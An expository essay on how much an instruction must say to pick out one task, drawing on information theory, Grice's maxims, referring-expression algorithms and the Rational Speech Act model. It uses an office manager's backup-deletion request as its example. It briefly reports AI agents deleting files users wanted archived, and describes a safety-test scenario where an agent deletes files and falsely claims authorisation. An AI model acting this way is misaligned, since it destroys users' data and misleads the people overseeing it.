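# How much a human must say for an instruction to uniquely pick out the intended task

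## What it means for an instruction to pick out one task

An instruction rarely states everything the speaker wants. The listener works out the rest from the situation, from what the two of them already know, or by asking. Pragmatics studies how people use context to understand one another in this way. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can be used to measure how much information the words themselves must supply. This now matters for software too, because people give tasks to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads a request in plain English and then acts on files, accounts or websites.

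Take an office manager who keeps backups on her laptop and on a server, and who tells an assistant with access to both: "Delete the old backups." She could mean any of these:

1. Erase every laptop backup that is more than 30 days old.
2. Erase every laptop backup except the newest.
3. Erase every server backup that is more than 30 days old.
4. Erase every server backup except the newest.
5. List the laptop backups that are more than 30 days old, and erase them once she approves.
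6. List every laptop backup except the newest, and erase them once she approves.
7. List the server backups that are more than 30 days old, and erase them once she approves.
8. List every server backup except the newest, and erase them once she approves.

If the laptop last made a backup 40 days ago, the first task deletes every copy on it, while the second keeps the most recent one. Agents make mistakes of this sort. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 76 of them the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files the user had asked it to archive, and in 50 it got the scope wrong. People file such reports only when something breaks, so the counts don't measure how often agents get it right.

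The eight tasks are the assistant's candidate set, the tasks it considers possible before she speaks. A real candidate set would be far larger and include unrelated tasks, such as fixing the printer, but to keep the arithmetic small, suppose the assistant already knows that some backups are due to be deleted. The prior is the probability it gives each candidate before she speaks. If she means the first task, the other seven are distractors. "Delete the old backups" is an underspecified instruction because it fits all eight tasks and she would object to at least some of them.

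A distinguishing description is true of the task the user wants and false of every distractor. An example is "Erase the laptop backups that are more than 30 days old, and don't check with me first." The definition comes from work on describing physical objects. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* (Dale and Reiter, 1994) adds that the hearer must be able to tell that the description fits the right thing and nothing else. It borrows an example from Appelt, in which a bus passenger asks a stranger where to get off and hears "Get off one stop before I do." The description fits exactly one stop, but it doesn't help a passenger who doesn't know where the stranger is getting off. "Delete everything from before the migration" has the same defect if the assistant doesn't know when the migration took place.

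Whether a description works therefore depends on what the listener knows, and the speaker must judge what that is. Common ground is what speaker and listener both know, and know that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) distinguishes it from information that two people merely both have. If Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. A single email addressed to both would make it common ground. Philosophers disagree about what this sharing consists of. Some explain it in terms of beliefs about beliefs (both believe the fact, both believe that both believe it, and so on) and argue over whether the series ever stops, while others explain it in terms of norms.

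The manager needs only the first couple of steps. Suppose that she and the assistant have each heard, separately, that the server holds the only copy of last year's accounts. The assistant will probably spare the server, but she can't count on that because she doesn't know that the assistant has heard about the accounts, so she has to mention it. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) lists social norms, the goal of the task, general knowledge and the conversation so far among the main ingredients of common ground. When people share enough of these, a cook can ask for "the knife" and get the bread knife.

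### Counting in bits

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside what messages mean and treated each one as a selection from a set of possible messages. He used a logarithm to measure the number of possible messages, in units called bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Stone (2018), in *Information Theory*, gives the example of a traveller who doesn't know the way and needs one bit at each fork in the road. Three forks in a row lead to eight possible destinations, so reaching a particular one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

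The manager's eight tasks, like Stone's roads, come from three two-way choices. The backups are on the laptop or the server, "old" means more than 30 days old or anything but the newest, and the assistant acts at once or waits for approval. If all eight tasks are equally likely, the instruction must supply 3 bits. "Laptop" leaves four candidates, "more than 30 days old" leaves two, and "don't check with me first" leaves one.

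Context can do part of this work. Say the manager has asked for the first task many times, so that the assistant now gives it a probability of 1/2 and divides the other half evenly among the remaining seven. One bit is then enough. All that remains open is whether she wants what she always wants, and "the usual" answers that. The general rule is

bits the words must supply = log₂(1 / P(task | context)),

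where P(task | context) is the probability that the listener, knowing the context, gives the intended task before hearing the words. At a probability of 0.9 the words need supply only about 0.15 bits, and at a probability of 1 she need not speak at all.

The same history means that an unusual request must carry more information. Each of the other seven tasks now has a probability of 1/14, so specifying one takes log₂ 14, or about 3.8 bits, up from 3 bits when the assistant knew nothing of her habits. The average over all eight tasks, weighted by how likely she is to want each one, still falls from 3 bits to 2.4. In *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) build on a general theorem that an informative context always reduces the information that words must carry, averaged over contexts. They were arguing against Noam Chomsky, who had pointed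 to ambiguity as a sign that language is badly designed for communication. They argue that an efficient language should look ambiguous out of context, because spelling out what the listener can already see is wasted effort. For example, "run" has many meanings in a dictionary, but only a few of them are likely at a baseball game.

The rule measures information in bits and does not determine how long the sentence must be. "The usual" can pick out the same task as a paragraph of explanation. A more serious limitation is that the formula uses the listener's probability, which the speaker can only estimate when choosing words. Piantadosi and colleagues explicitly assume that both sides have similar expectations about language and the world, and the same ability to use context. The manager thinks "the usual" gives exactly enough information, but an assistant who started this morning has never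 seen the usual task. For that assistant, the phrase rules out none of the eight tasks, and a guess is right one time in eight.

### How tasks differ from objects

Much of the research on descriptions uses reference games, in which a speaker describes one of a few objects and both players can see the whole candidate set. Fried and colleagues mention a game with three colour swatches. With instructions, they note, the listener often faces exponentially many alternatives. A route with twenty forks, for example, has over a million possible endings. Nobody lists all the alternatives, so an assistant that thinks of the server works from a different candidate set than one that doesn't, and the manager can't easily tell which assistant she is talking to.

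A task also usually has more than one correct outcome. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, distinguish the output a person envisions from the set of outputs that person would accept. If the manager pictures the first task but would be just as happy with the second, two of the eight candidates are acceptable and the requirement falls from 3 bits to log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. They call this quantity task specificity, the least information, in bits, that an output must carry about what the speaker envisions in order to be acceptable. They also derive from it a minimum length for the description. To "pick out one task", then, an instruction has to lead the listener to an acceptable output, but it need not fix every detail of that output.

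The hardest difference to handle is that the speaker may not have thought of some of the candidate tasks. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks a coding agent to add a module that retries the payment. The request is sensible, but according to the logs, most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so a plain retry would charge the customer twice. The owner left out "charge each order once" because it had never occurred to them. In 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents, Liu and colleagues found that 56% of first instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. The agent could have inferred only 52% of the useful requirements that users added later from the project itself.

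They then built test tasks in which a simulated user doesn't know some of the requirements, but the project's files and behaviour reveal them. The success rates of eight frontier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were 53 to 67 percentage points lower when the models received the user's partial instruction instead of a full one. The models could ask the user questions throughout, but a user can't report requirements she doesn't know about.

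Sometimes the project does not contain the answer either, because the user has not yet formed the preference. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents with simulated users, includes preferences that form only when the agent shows the user something. For example, a shopper looking for running shoes may have no view on carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has them, so asking directly would not reveal this preference. Such preferences, and those that no available option could satisfy, were the hardest for all five models tested. The strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. The log₂ rule does not apply when the preference has yet to form, because it assumes an intended task already exists and has a probability.

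### Why speakers leave things out

Most omissions are deliberate, or at least ones speakers are comfortable making, because planning and producing speech takes more effort than drawing an inference. *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP* (Pezzelle, 2023) gives the example "They put the flowers there." A listener who sees the speaker nod towards a vase on the windowsill needs nothing more, and it would be tedious to specify the light blue vase on the windowsill at the end of the hallway.

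Saving effort is not the whole story, however, because speakers also differ in how much they care about what they leave unsaid. Wagner and colleagues sort omissions by what the speaker wants from the listener, and the distinction carries over to the manager:

- She expects the assistant to infer that she means her own backups and not her colleagues'. There is a right answer, and erasing a colleague's files is a failure even though she never mentioned them.
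- She leaves it to the assistant's judgement how old is old. Cut-offs of 25 and 35 days might both be fine. A cut-off of two days would not be, since she was relying on the assistant to choose sensibly.
- She does not care whether it erases the largest files first or the smallest. No choice here can be a mistake.

So two assistants can carry out the same instruction differently and both understand it correctly, and a test that counts every difference as an error will include some that the speaker would not consider errors. It is worse for a listener to assume that the speaker left a matter open when she had firm views on it. This can happen because the wording does not show which omissions matter to her. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, contains a scenario close to the manager's. The user asks the agent to find old files that look unused and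 to report which would free the most space. The scenario then adds a nudge to clean one batch first and check later, and the agent deletes the largest candidates, claiming that the user had authorised it. The scenario defines the safe course as returning the ranked list and asking the user to confirm the exact files.

*AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents working from incomplete instructions, advises users to state first what the agent may open, what it may do, and which changes need approval. It then advises stating the expected result, because a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change are different outcomes. This advice is based on the study's findings, but the study did not test whether following it helps.

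### Enough, and no more than enough

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard account of how much a cooperative speaker should say. Its two maxims of quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and "Do not make your contribution more informative than is required." Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car. If the job needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six. He stated the maxims for exchanges of information, but remarked that the scheme would have to be extended to cover directing other people's actions, which is what an instruction does.

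If the manager knew the assistant's candidate set and prior exactly, the two maxims would never conflict, because she could supply her 3 bits and stop. But she is unsure whether the assistant is considering the server. The phrase "on the laptop" is necessary if it is, and otherwise is overspecification, meaning that it rules out no remaining distractor. Guarding against saying too little therefore makes her more likely to say too much. Piantadosi and colleagues describe a similar tension between clarity and ease. Pilots say "Bravo" for B because the longer name is easier to understand over a bad radio connection, while pronouns are shorter but less clear.

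Saying too little can do more harm than saying too much. Leaving out two words might lose last year's accounts, while two surplus words take only a second to say. Grice had doubts about his second maxim, which warns against saying too much, and conceded that the excess might only waste time. He also saw that it could mislead, because hearers may look for a point in it, though he suspected that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", already covered this. Dale and Reiter give the example of a room that contains a single table. A visitor told to sit by "the brown wooden table" may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. Similarly, an assistant that had not considered the server may hear "on the laptop" and conclude that the manager has some reason for keeping the server's backups. An assistant that reasons this way about why she chose those words is a pragmatic listener, and it can draw conclusions,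 possibly false ones, even from a redundant phrase.

Five of the ten cases below concern objects. One covers algorithms that compute a shortest distinguishing description, and another covers a game in which listeners infer more from a word than its literal meaning. The other three cover experiments on unneeded colour and size words, on partners who shorten their descriptions of abstract shapes over repeated rounds, and on pairs in which one person can see objects hidden from the other. The remaining five cases concern tasks: an assistant that infers a goal from an ambiguous request, describing images in words, prompts that leave out requirements, building and drawing requests where the listener may ask questions before acting, and AI agents that exceed their instructions.

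## Dale and Reiter's algorithms: the shortest description that rules out everything else

Programs that write text for people constantly have to refer to things. A travel adviser mentions "the cheapest flight", and a robot that assembles toys with a person asks for "the green bolt". Researchers call the task of producing such phrases *referring-expression generation*. Krahmer and van Deemter, in *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions* (2012), note that nearly every practical text-writing system had a component for it.

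The best-known algorithms choose which properties to mention and leave the grammar to another program. They take as input a target, its distractors and a table that gives each object a value, such as black, for each attribute, such as colour. A property is an attribute together with its value. The algorithms output a distinguishing description, which is a set of the target's properties chosen so that every distractor lacks at least one of them.

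A program can find a description that rules out everything else, if one exists, by listing everything true of the target. That list may be very long, so the hard part is deciding what to leave out. Dale and Reiter compared four procedures for this, each based on a different reading of Grice's advice to say no more than necessary.

### Four ways to be brief

In their example, the target is a small black dog, and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat.

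Full Brevity always returns a description with the fewest possible properties. The simplest program for it tries every single property, then every pair, then every set of three. No single property works here, because "dog" also fits the white dog, and "small" and "black" also fit the cat. The pair "small" and "black" still fits the cat, but "black" and "dog" fit only the target, as do "small" and "dog". After checking at most six descriptions, the program has two equally short answers, "the black dog" and "the small dog", and the rule doesn't determine which one to use.

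The Greedy Heuristic builds a description one property at a time, always adding the property that eliminates the most remaining distractors. If all candidates are equally likely, this is the property that supplies the most bits. The resulting description can still be longer than necessary. Dale and Reiter show this with seven cups, of which the target is large, red and plastic. "Plastic" eliminates four of the six distractors, while "large" and "red" eliminate three each, so the heuristic starts with "plastic". That leaves a small red plastic cup and a large blue plastic cup, so it must add both "large" and "red" to eliminate them. It produces "the large red plastic cup", although "the large red cup" would have been enough.

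Local Brevity takes a description that already works, such as the greedy one, and edits it until no edit helps. It can drop an unnecessary property, replace several properties with a single new one, or swap an unusual word for an ordinary one. Dropping "plastic" fixes the description of the cup. But the procedure adds new properties one at a time, so it can miss a shorter description if the only one available replaces three old properties with two new ones.

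The Incremental Algorithm, which Dale and Reiter recommended, goes once through a fixed list of attributes, such as type, then colour, then size. Its designer chooses the order, called the preference order, and the algorithm doesn't search for the most useful attribute. It adds a property if that property eliminates at least one remaining distractor, skips it otherwise, and stops when no distractors remain. It uses the ordinary word for a thing ("dog") unless a more specific one ("chihuahua") would eliminate more distractors. It never removes a property it has added, and if the finished description has no noun, it adds one.

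If the program checks type, then colour, then size, "dog" eliminates the cat and "black" eliminates the white dog, so it returns "the black dog". If it checks size before colour, it returns "the small dog". Both descriptions are as short as Full Brevity's.

If the cat is white, the two procedures select different properties. "Black" now eliminates both distractors by itself, so Full Brevity returns only that property, and adding a noun gives "the black dog". An incremental program that checks type first returns two properties, "dog" and "black", which give the same wording. If the order is size, colour, type, "small" eliminates the large dog and "black" eliminates the cat, and adding the noun gives "the small black dog".

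"Small" is redundant in that phrase because "black" also eliminates the large dog. The redundancy is a side effect of how the program works. "Small" eliminated a distractor when the program added it, and the program never goes back to check whether the word is still necessary.

The Incremental Algorithm sometimes includes unnecessary words, which Dale and Reiter counted in its favour because people do too. People identifying a white bird next to a black cup and a white cup generally say "the white bird", even though "the bird" would do. Eye-tracking shows that speakers can start talking before they have looked at everything, so a speaker who notices the black cup first might say "white" to exclude it, then notice the white cup and add "bird", which makes "white" unnecessary. This can only explain extra words that excluded something when they were chosen, so the algorithm would never produce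 "white" if both cups were white.

How much redundancy the algorithm produces depends heavily on the preference order. Van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues (2011), in *Generation of Referring Expressions*, give an example with seven dogs, only one of which is both black and kept outdoors. If the order starts with colour and then where the dog lives, the algorithm produces this two-property description. If it starts with whether the dog has a tail, then colour, breed and home, the algorithm produces "the black poodle with a tail, which sleeps outdoors".

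### The cost of finding the shortest description

Each property of the target eliminates some of the distractors, and the shortest description is the smallest set of properties that together eliminate them all. Finding it is the minimum set cover problem, which is NP-hard. If an algorithm could solve it in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, there would also be such algorithms for a huge family of other problems for which nobody has found one. The problem is difficult because different properties can eliminate the same distractors, so a program can't judge the words one by one. "Plastic" was the most useful single word for the cup, but it eliminated no further distractors once the description included "large" and "red".

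The simple search that tries every combination soon has a great deal to do. Dale and Reiter calculate that if the target has 10 known properties and the shortest description needs 3 of them, the program must check 175 descriptions. With 20 properties and a description of 4, the number is over 6,000, and with 50 properties and a description of 5, it is over 2,000,000. They estimate the typical running times as follows, where *a* is the number of properties known to be true of the target, *d* the number of distractors, and *m* the number of properties in the final description:

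| Procedure | Running time grows roughly as | With *a* = 20, *d* = 50, *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full Brevity | *a* to the power *m* | over 6,000 descriptions, each to compare with the distractors |
| Greedy Heuristic | *a* × *d* × *m* | 4,000 steps |
| Local Brevity | *a* × *d* × *m* | 4,000 steps |
| Incremental Algorithm | *d* × *m* | 200 steps |

The Incremental Algorithm is faster because it follows its list and doesn't compare all the available properties at every step.

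Van Deemter and colleagues doubted that the difference in running time matters much. Complexity theory usually puts the greedy and incremental procedures in the same class because both run in polynomial time. Full Brevity does too if we assume that no description contains more than, say, a hundred properties, which shows how little the label can mean in practice. They also asked why anyone should prefer a fast program to a slower one that writes better descriptions. Their objection seems right for small scenes, because a computer can do 6,000 short checks in a fraction of a second. The case for the Incremental Algorithm then rests mainly on the claim that it describes things the way people do.

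### Comparison with human descriptions

To test that claim, van Deemter and colleagues used the TUNA corpus, which contains 2,280 descriptions that 60 people typed over the internet. Each screen showed one or two targets, marked with red borders, among six distractors. Some screens showed furniture and others black-and-white photographs of men. The participants believed they were writing for a program that would find and remove the objects.

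The researchers measured similarity with the Dice score, which is twice the number of attributes that two descriptions share, divided by the total number of attributes in both. If a person writes "the small red chair" and the program produces "the red chair", the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8. A score of 1 is an exact match. For single targets, the averages were:

| Procedure | Furniture: Dice | Furniture: exact matches | Faces: Dice | Faces: exact matches |
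|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, best order tested | 0.917 | 60.9% | 0.844 | 44.7% |
| Full Brevity | 0.841 | 39.1% | 0.764 | 34.1% |
| Greedy Heuristic | 0.829 | 37.2% | 0.693 | 8.3% |
| Incremental, random choices | 0.840 | 31.4% | 0.598 | 11.4% |
| Incremental, worst order tested | 0.780 | 18.6% | 0.344 | 0% |

The Incremental Algorithm had both the best and the worst scores, depending on the order in which it considered attributes. For furniture, a designer could have guessed a good order, because earlier experiments had found that speakers favour colour, and the two orders that began with colour did best. Little research existed on how people describe faces, so Van Deemter and colleagues counted attributes in a separate sample. Beards, glasses and hair were the most frequent, and the team tried these three in every order. The order glasses, beard, hair gave the 44.7% in the table,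 while hair, glasses, beard gave 3.8%, far below Full Brevity.

All the procedures did worse at describing two pieces of furniture at once. The best order matched people's descriptions exactly only 7% of the time. People tended to write "the blue desk and the blue chair", repeating a colour that the programs mentioned once.

Research teams also tested their programs on the corpus in a series of competitions, called shared tasks. Thirteen teams entered 22 algorithms in 2007. For the 2008 competition, the organisers collected new descriptions from people who imagined a human reader, and van Deemter and colleagues repeated their comparison on these. For furniture, the colour-first orders scored 0.916, with 69.1% exact matches, while Full Brevity and the Greedy Heuristic both scored 0.845, with 37.5%. For faces, the best order scored 0.811, with 33.9% exact matches, while the other two procedures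 both scored 0.642, with 19.6%.

An earlier test had seemed to favour the Incremental Algorithm. Viethen and Dale asked people to describe coloured drawers in a filing cabinet, and found that the Incremental Algorithm could reproduce 95.1% of the descriptions, against 79.6% for the Greedy Heuristic. But van Deemter and colleagues point out that the 95.1% includes every description that any of the 24 possible preference orders produced. A working program has to choose one order in advance. Van Deemter and colleagues concluded that someone who needs descriptions in an unfamiliar domain might do better with the Greedy Heuristic than with an untested order.

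Krahmer, Koolen and Theune (2012), in *Is It That Difficult to Find a Good Preference Order*, replied that a good order is easier to find than this suggests. Ten attributes can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but most of these orders differ only near the end of the list, which the program seldom reaches. They ranked attributes by how often people had used them in small random samples of descriptions. For furniture, five descriptions gave a Dice score of 0.829 and 55.3% exact matches, and using all 165 available descriptions brought no improvement.

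Their result for faces is weaker. Ten descriptions gave a Dice score of 0.682 and 21.1% exact matches, while all 136 gave 0.724 and 31.6%. The difference in Dice scores was not statistically significant, but they tested on only 38 descriptions, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

In a survey that drew on the TUNA results, Krahmer and van Deemter concluded that the Incremental Algorithm beats its rivals when it considers attributes in the best order, but does far worse with many other orders, and that there is no known procedure for finding a good one. People also added redundant information in ways the standard algorithms did not reproduce, and their descriptions varied from person to person and from one occasion to the next.

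The survey also reports that in the shared tasks, how closely a program's descriptions resembled people's had essentially no correlation with how quickly and accurately readers found the target. A high Dice score therefore shows that a program chooses the attributes a person would choose, but it is poor evidence that a listener will find the right object. One possible explanation for the lack of correlation is that people are not always good at describing things for others. Krahmer and van Deemter thought that in simple scenes, the algorithms of the time could produce natural descriptions that might even be more helpful than people's, but they considered many of the problems outside such scenes unsolved.

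### From objects to tasks

The office manager's eight backup tasks cover every combination of three two-way choices, so a description that omits any one choice also fits a second task. The shortest description of each task therefore has three properties, and all four procedures return the same three.

Suppose instead that she tells the assistant, "Tidy the repository," where the repository is the folder that holds a software project's files and their change history. The algorithms assume that each property is either true or false of each candidate, that the listener has the same information as the program, and that the program has a complete, finite list of candidates. All three assumptions fail here. The incomplete list is the most serious problem because better wording can't fix an omission that the speaker hasn't noticed.

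Tidiness comes in degrees, and what counts as tidy varies between projects. Krahmer and van Deemter discuss the same difficulty with "old". The older of two men in a picture is no longer the obvious "old man" once a pensioner joins them. For attributes such as height, a program can store exact measurements and use them to work out who is "the tall man". The manager did much the same when she replaced "old" with "more than 30 days old". No measurement corresponds to "tidy", but she could ask the assistant to delete every script that no other file uses, since a script either is or isn't used by another file. A precise instruction like this can still pick out the wrong task, because someone may run one of those scripts by hand once a year.

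The listener may also be unable to tell which candidates a property fits. Dale and Reiter's algorithm partly accounts for this with a function named UserKnows, which checks whether the user knows, or can easily see, that a property applies to an object. A property eliminates a distractor only if the user can tell that the distractor lacks it. But when Dale and Reiter built the algorithm into IDAS, a system that wrote help texts for electronic machinery, the function returned "true" for every accurate property, on the assumption that the reader could see any property the program mentioned.

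They had evidence that this can go wrong. In a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture, the written instructions mentioned a "lag screw", and one person had to explain to the other that this meant the long screw. The instructions also gave exact lengths for bolts, such as 3¼ inches, while the two people said "the long bolt". Dale and Reiter suggest that the writers used measurements because they couldn't predict what the reader would have in front of them. Someone who writes an instruction for an AI agent may be in the same position. "Remove the generated files" works only if the agent can tell which files a program generated. Explaining the term or naming the folder solves this, but makes the instruction a few words longer.

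The list of candidate outcomes can be too long to check one by one. If the repository has 200 files, and the assistant can keep, archive or delete each one, there are 3 to the power 200 possible outcomes, or about 10 to the power 95. Even the Incremental Algorithm could not get through them, because its running time grows with the number of distractors. People get around this by ruling out choices rather than individual outcomes. The three words "Don't delete anything" exclude all but a minute fraction of the possibilities.

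The original algorithms could not have produced that instruction, because they combine only positive properties. Krahmer and van Deemter describe a later version that also uses "not" and "or", for cases such as "the cat not owned by Mary". This version finds a description that singles out the target whenever the available properties make one possible. The manager also has an easier job than someone describing an object, because her instruction only has to lead to an outcome she would accept. If she doesn't mind whether the assistant archives unused scripts or deletes them, "archive the unused scripts" is enough.

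All this still requires her to know which choices are open. Suppose she never imagines that the assistant might erase part of the project's change record to save space. Her list of distractors then omits that outcome. An algorithm working from her list would rule out everything on it and return a description that it counts as distinguishing, even though the description does not exclude erasing the record. The shop owner who asked for a payment retry was in this position.

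Adding every conceivable outcome to the list would make the description too long. The four procedures treat all distractors alike, however improbable, so a complete description would also have to tell the assistant not to delete the repository or publish it. People leave such instructions out because they expect the listener to already consider these outcomes very unlikely.

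## Frank and Goodman's reference game: how a listener gets more from a word than it says

Dale and Reiter's algorithms check only whether each property is true of the distractors. A human listener can also consider why the speaker chose one word over another. Suppose a speaker may use only one word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and she says "blue". The word fits both the blue square and the blue circle. But if she had wanted the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits nothing else. She had no such word for the blue square, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so she probably means the blue square.

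In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned this reasoning into a formula that predicts how confident the listener should be. It became known as the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, a probabilistic model in which speaker and listener reason about each other. Researchers have since extended it to words that fit some objects better than others, and to goals instead of objects.

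### The three equations

Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets the model out as three rules. The first describes a literal listener (L₀), the second a speaker who anticipates that listener (S₁), and the third a pragmatic listener who anticipates that speaker (L₁):

L₀(t | w) ∝ ⟦w⟧(t) × P(t)

S₁(w | t) ∝ exp(α × [ln L₀(t | w) − cost(w)])

L₁(t | w) ∝ S₁(w | t) × P(t)

Here *t* is an object the speaker might mean, *w* is a word she might say, and P(t) is the prior. The term ⟦w⟧(t) equals 1 if the word is true of the object and 0 if not. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Computing the right-hand side for every option and dividing each result by the total gives probabilities that add up to 1.

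The literal listener rules out every object the word doesn't describe and weighs the rest by their prior probability. Degen notes that researchers don't usually claim such listeners exist. Researchers need one only as a starting point, because otherwise the speaker would reason about a listener who reasons about a speaker, and so on without end.

S₁(w | t) is the probability that a speaker who means *t* will say *w*. It depends on the score in square brackets, which rises with the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability that a literal listener would pick the right object, and falls with cost(w), the effort of using the word. This effort might be greater for long or rare words. The exponential function (exp) turns the scores into positive numbers, and the rationality parameter α sets how strongly the scores affect the speaker's choice. At α = 0, she picks a true word at random. As α grows,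 she picks the word with the best score more consistently.

The pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, to infer the object from the word. For each object, the listener multiplies the object's prior probability by the chance that the speaker would have used that word for it.

Frank and Goodman used a simple version that set α to 1, gave all words the same cost, and had the speaker imagine a literal listener who considers all matching objects equally likely. The speaker's chance of using a true word is then inversely proportional to the number of objects it fits.

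### What "blue" tells the listener

For this example, we assume that the three objects have equal priors and that words take no effort to say. The speaker's rule then simplifies to S₁(w | t) ∝ L₀(t | w)^α.

The literal listener who hears "blue" rules out the green square and gives each of the other two objects a probability of 1/2. "Square" also leaves two objects, each with a probability of 1/2. "Circle" and "green" each leave only one object, which has a probability of 1.

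When a speaker with α = 1 means the blue square, her two true words, "blue" and "square", are equally good, so she says each half the time. If she means the blue circle, "blue" has a weight of 1/2 and "circle" a weight of 1. Dividing each by the total of 3/2 shows that she says "blue" 1/3 of the time and "circle" 2/3 of the time. If she means the green square, she never says "blue".

The pragmatic listener compares these chances. The priors are equal and cancel out, so the probability of the blue square is

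1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6.

With α = 4, a speaker who means the blue square still has two equally good words, and says "blue" half the time. A speaker who means the circle now gives "blue" a weight of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, against 1 for "circle", so she says "blue" only once in 17 times. The probability of the blue square becomes

1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/17) = 17/19, or about 0.89.

The listener needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information to single out one of three equally likely objects. The literal meaning of "blue" supplies 0.58 bits, leaving 1 bit missing. Reasoning about the speaker reduces the missing information to 0.74 bits if α is 1 and to 0.16 bits if α is 4. Full Brevity would require both "blue" and "square", since neither property alone excludes both distractors.

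Whether one word is enough depends on how carefully speakers choose their words, which α measures. Of the speakers who say "blue", 40% mean the circle if α is 1, and about 11% do if α is 4. A listener who acts on the most likely reading will pick the blue square in both cases, and will be wrong that often.

A word's cost also affects what the listener infers. Suppose "circle" is an awkward word with a cost of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. That halves its weight, so with α = 1, a speaker who means the circle says "blue" as often as "circle". A listener who hears "blue" then goes back to giving the circle a probability of 0.5, because the speaker's avoidance of an awkward word isn't evidence against the circle.

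The same goes for instructions. If the office manager says "delete" when she could as easily have said "list", the assistant has some reason to think she doesn't want a list first. If she leaves out "but keep the newest backup, even if it is more than 30 days old", the omission is weaker evidence of what she wants, because the clause is long, and it is no evidence if she never thought of the case.

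The listener's prior can also outweigh the speaker's choice of word. With α = 1, "blue" favours the square over the circle by 3 to 2, so a listener who already thought the circle twice as likely would still choose the circle. In Degen's everyday example, someone says that Alex ate some of the four cookies, which is literally true even if Alex ate them all. With equal priors and α = 1, the literal listener assigns a 25% probability to Alex having eaten all four. The pragmatic listener assigns about 6%, since a speaker who knew that Alex had eaten all four would usually have said "all". But a listener who knows that Alex nearly always finishes the plate may hear "some" and still think Alex most likely ate all four.

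### The experiment in *Science*

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people in the United States, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person answered one question about three objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. Participants answered by spreading bets that added up to 100 over the options. There were three groups:

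- In the speaker condition, 206 people bet on which of two words they would use for a marked object.
- In the salience condition, 276 people imagined that someone had used a word they didn't know for one of the objects, and bet on which object it was. Their bets served as the measured prior.
- In the listener condition, 263 people learned that the speaker had used a particular word, such as "blue", and bet on the object.

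The speakers' bets correlated at 0.98 with the model's predictions, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The salience bets alone hardly predicted the listeners' bets (a correlation of 0.19, not statistically significant). When Frank and Goodman combined the salience bets with the speaker rule, the correlation rose to 0.99.

Some of the predictions were easy to get right. If only one object is blue, any sensible listener who hears "blue" bets everything on it. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87.

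### A literal listener predicts as well

A high correlation doesn't show that people reason about the speaker unless a model without such reasoning does worse. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* that the 2012 study had no such comparison. In about a third of its questions, the word fitted only one object. In about another 40%, reasoning could not determine which object was meant. Only about 17% resembled the example of the blue square, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object. In the published graph for that kind of scene, listeners who heard a colour word chose each of the two objects it fitted about equally often.

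Sikos and colleagues built a literal listener that uses the measured priors and ignores the speaker's choice of words, which is equivalent to RSA with α = 0. They compared it with RSA at α = 1 in three experiments. They replaced most of the geometric shapes with coloured boots, mitts, fish and tables, and had participants pick one object instead of betting.

The first experiment had 3,374 participants and 24 combinations of scene and word. RSA's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with listeners' choices, and the literal listener's had a correlation of 0.89. Excluding predictions of 0 and 100 lowered these to 0.52 and 0.61. The difference between the models was statistically significant in both analyses. The second experiment, with 1,440 people, used only scenes in which reasoning should favour one object, and the models did about equally well, at 0.30 and 0.28. In the third, Sikos and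 colleagues tried to make 811 people care about the answer by telling them they had to work with a partner to disarm a bomb that a villain had planted in their city. The models again did about equally well, at 0.80 and 0.81.

Listeners' choices are easier to interpret than the correlations. In a scene with a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, the blue boot corresponds to the blue square, and listeners should favor it whether they hear "blue" or "boot". The table gives the share of listeners who chose it, and includes results from an earlier replication by Qing and Franke, as reported by Sikos and colleagues. With equal priors and α = 1, RSA predicts 60% in every case.

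| Experiment | After a colour word | After a shape word |
|---|---|---|
| Qing and Franke | 64% | 35% |
| Sikos and colleagues, first | 49% | 46% |
| Sikos and colleagues, second, boots and mitts | 64% | 45% |
| Sikos and colleagues, second, circles and squares | 56% | 45% |
| Sikos and colleagues, third | 61% | 37% |

Colour words usually worked about as RSA predicts, but shape words did not. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object, so a bare adjective such as "blue" makes them think about why the speaker chose it. The basic RSA model can't explain the difference because it treats both kinds of word alike.

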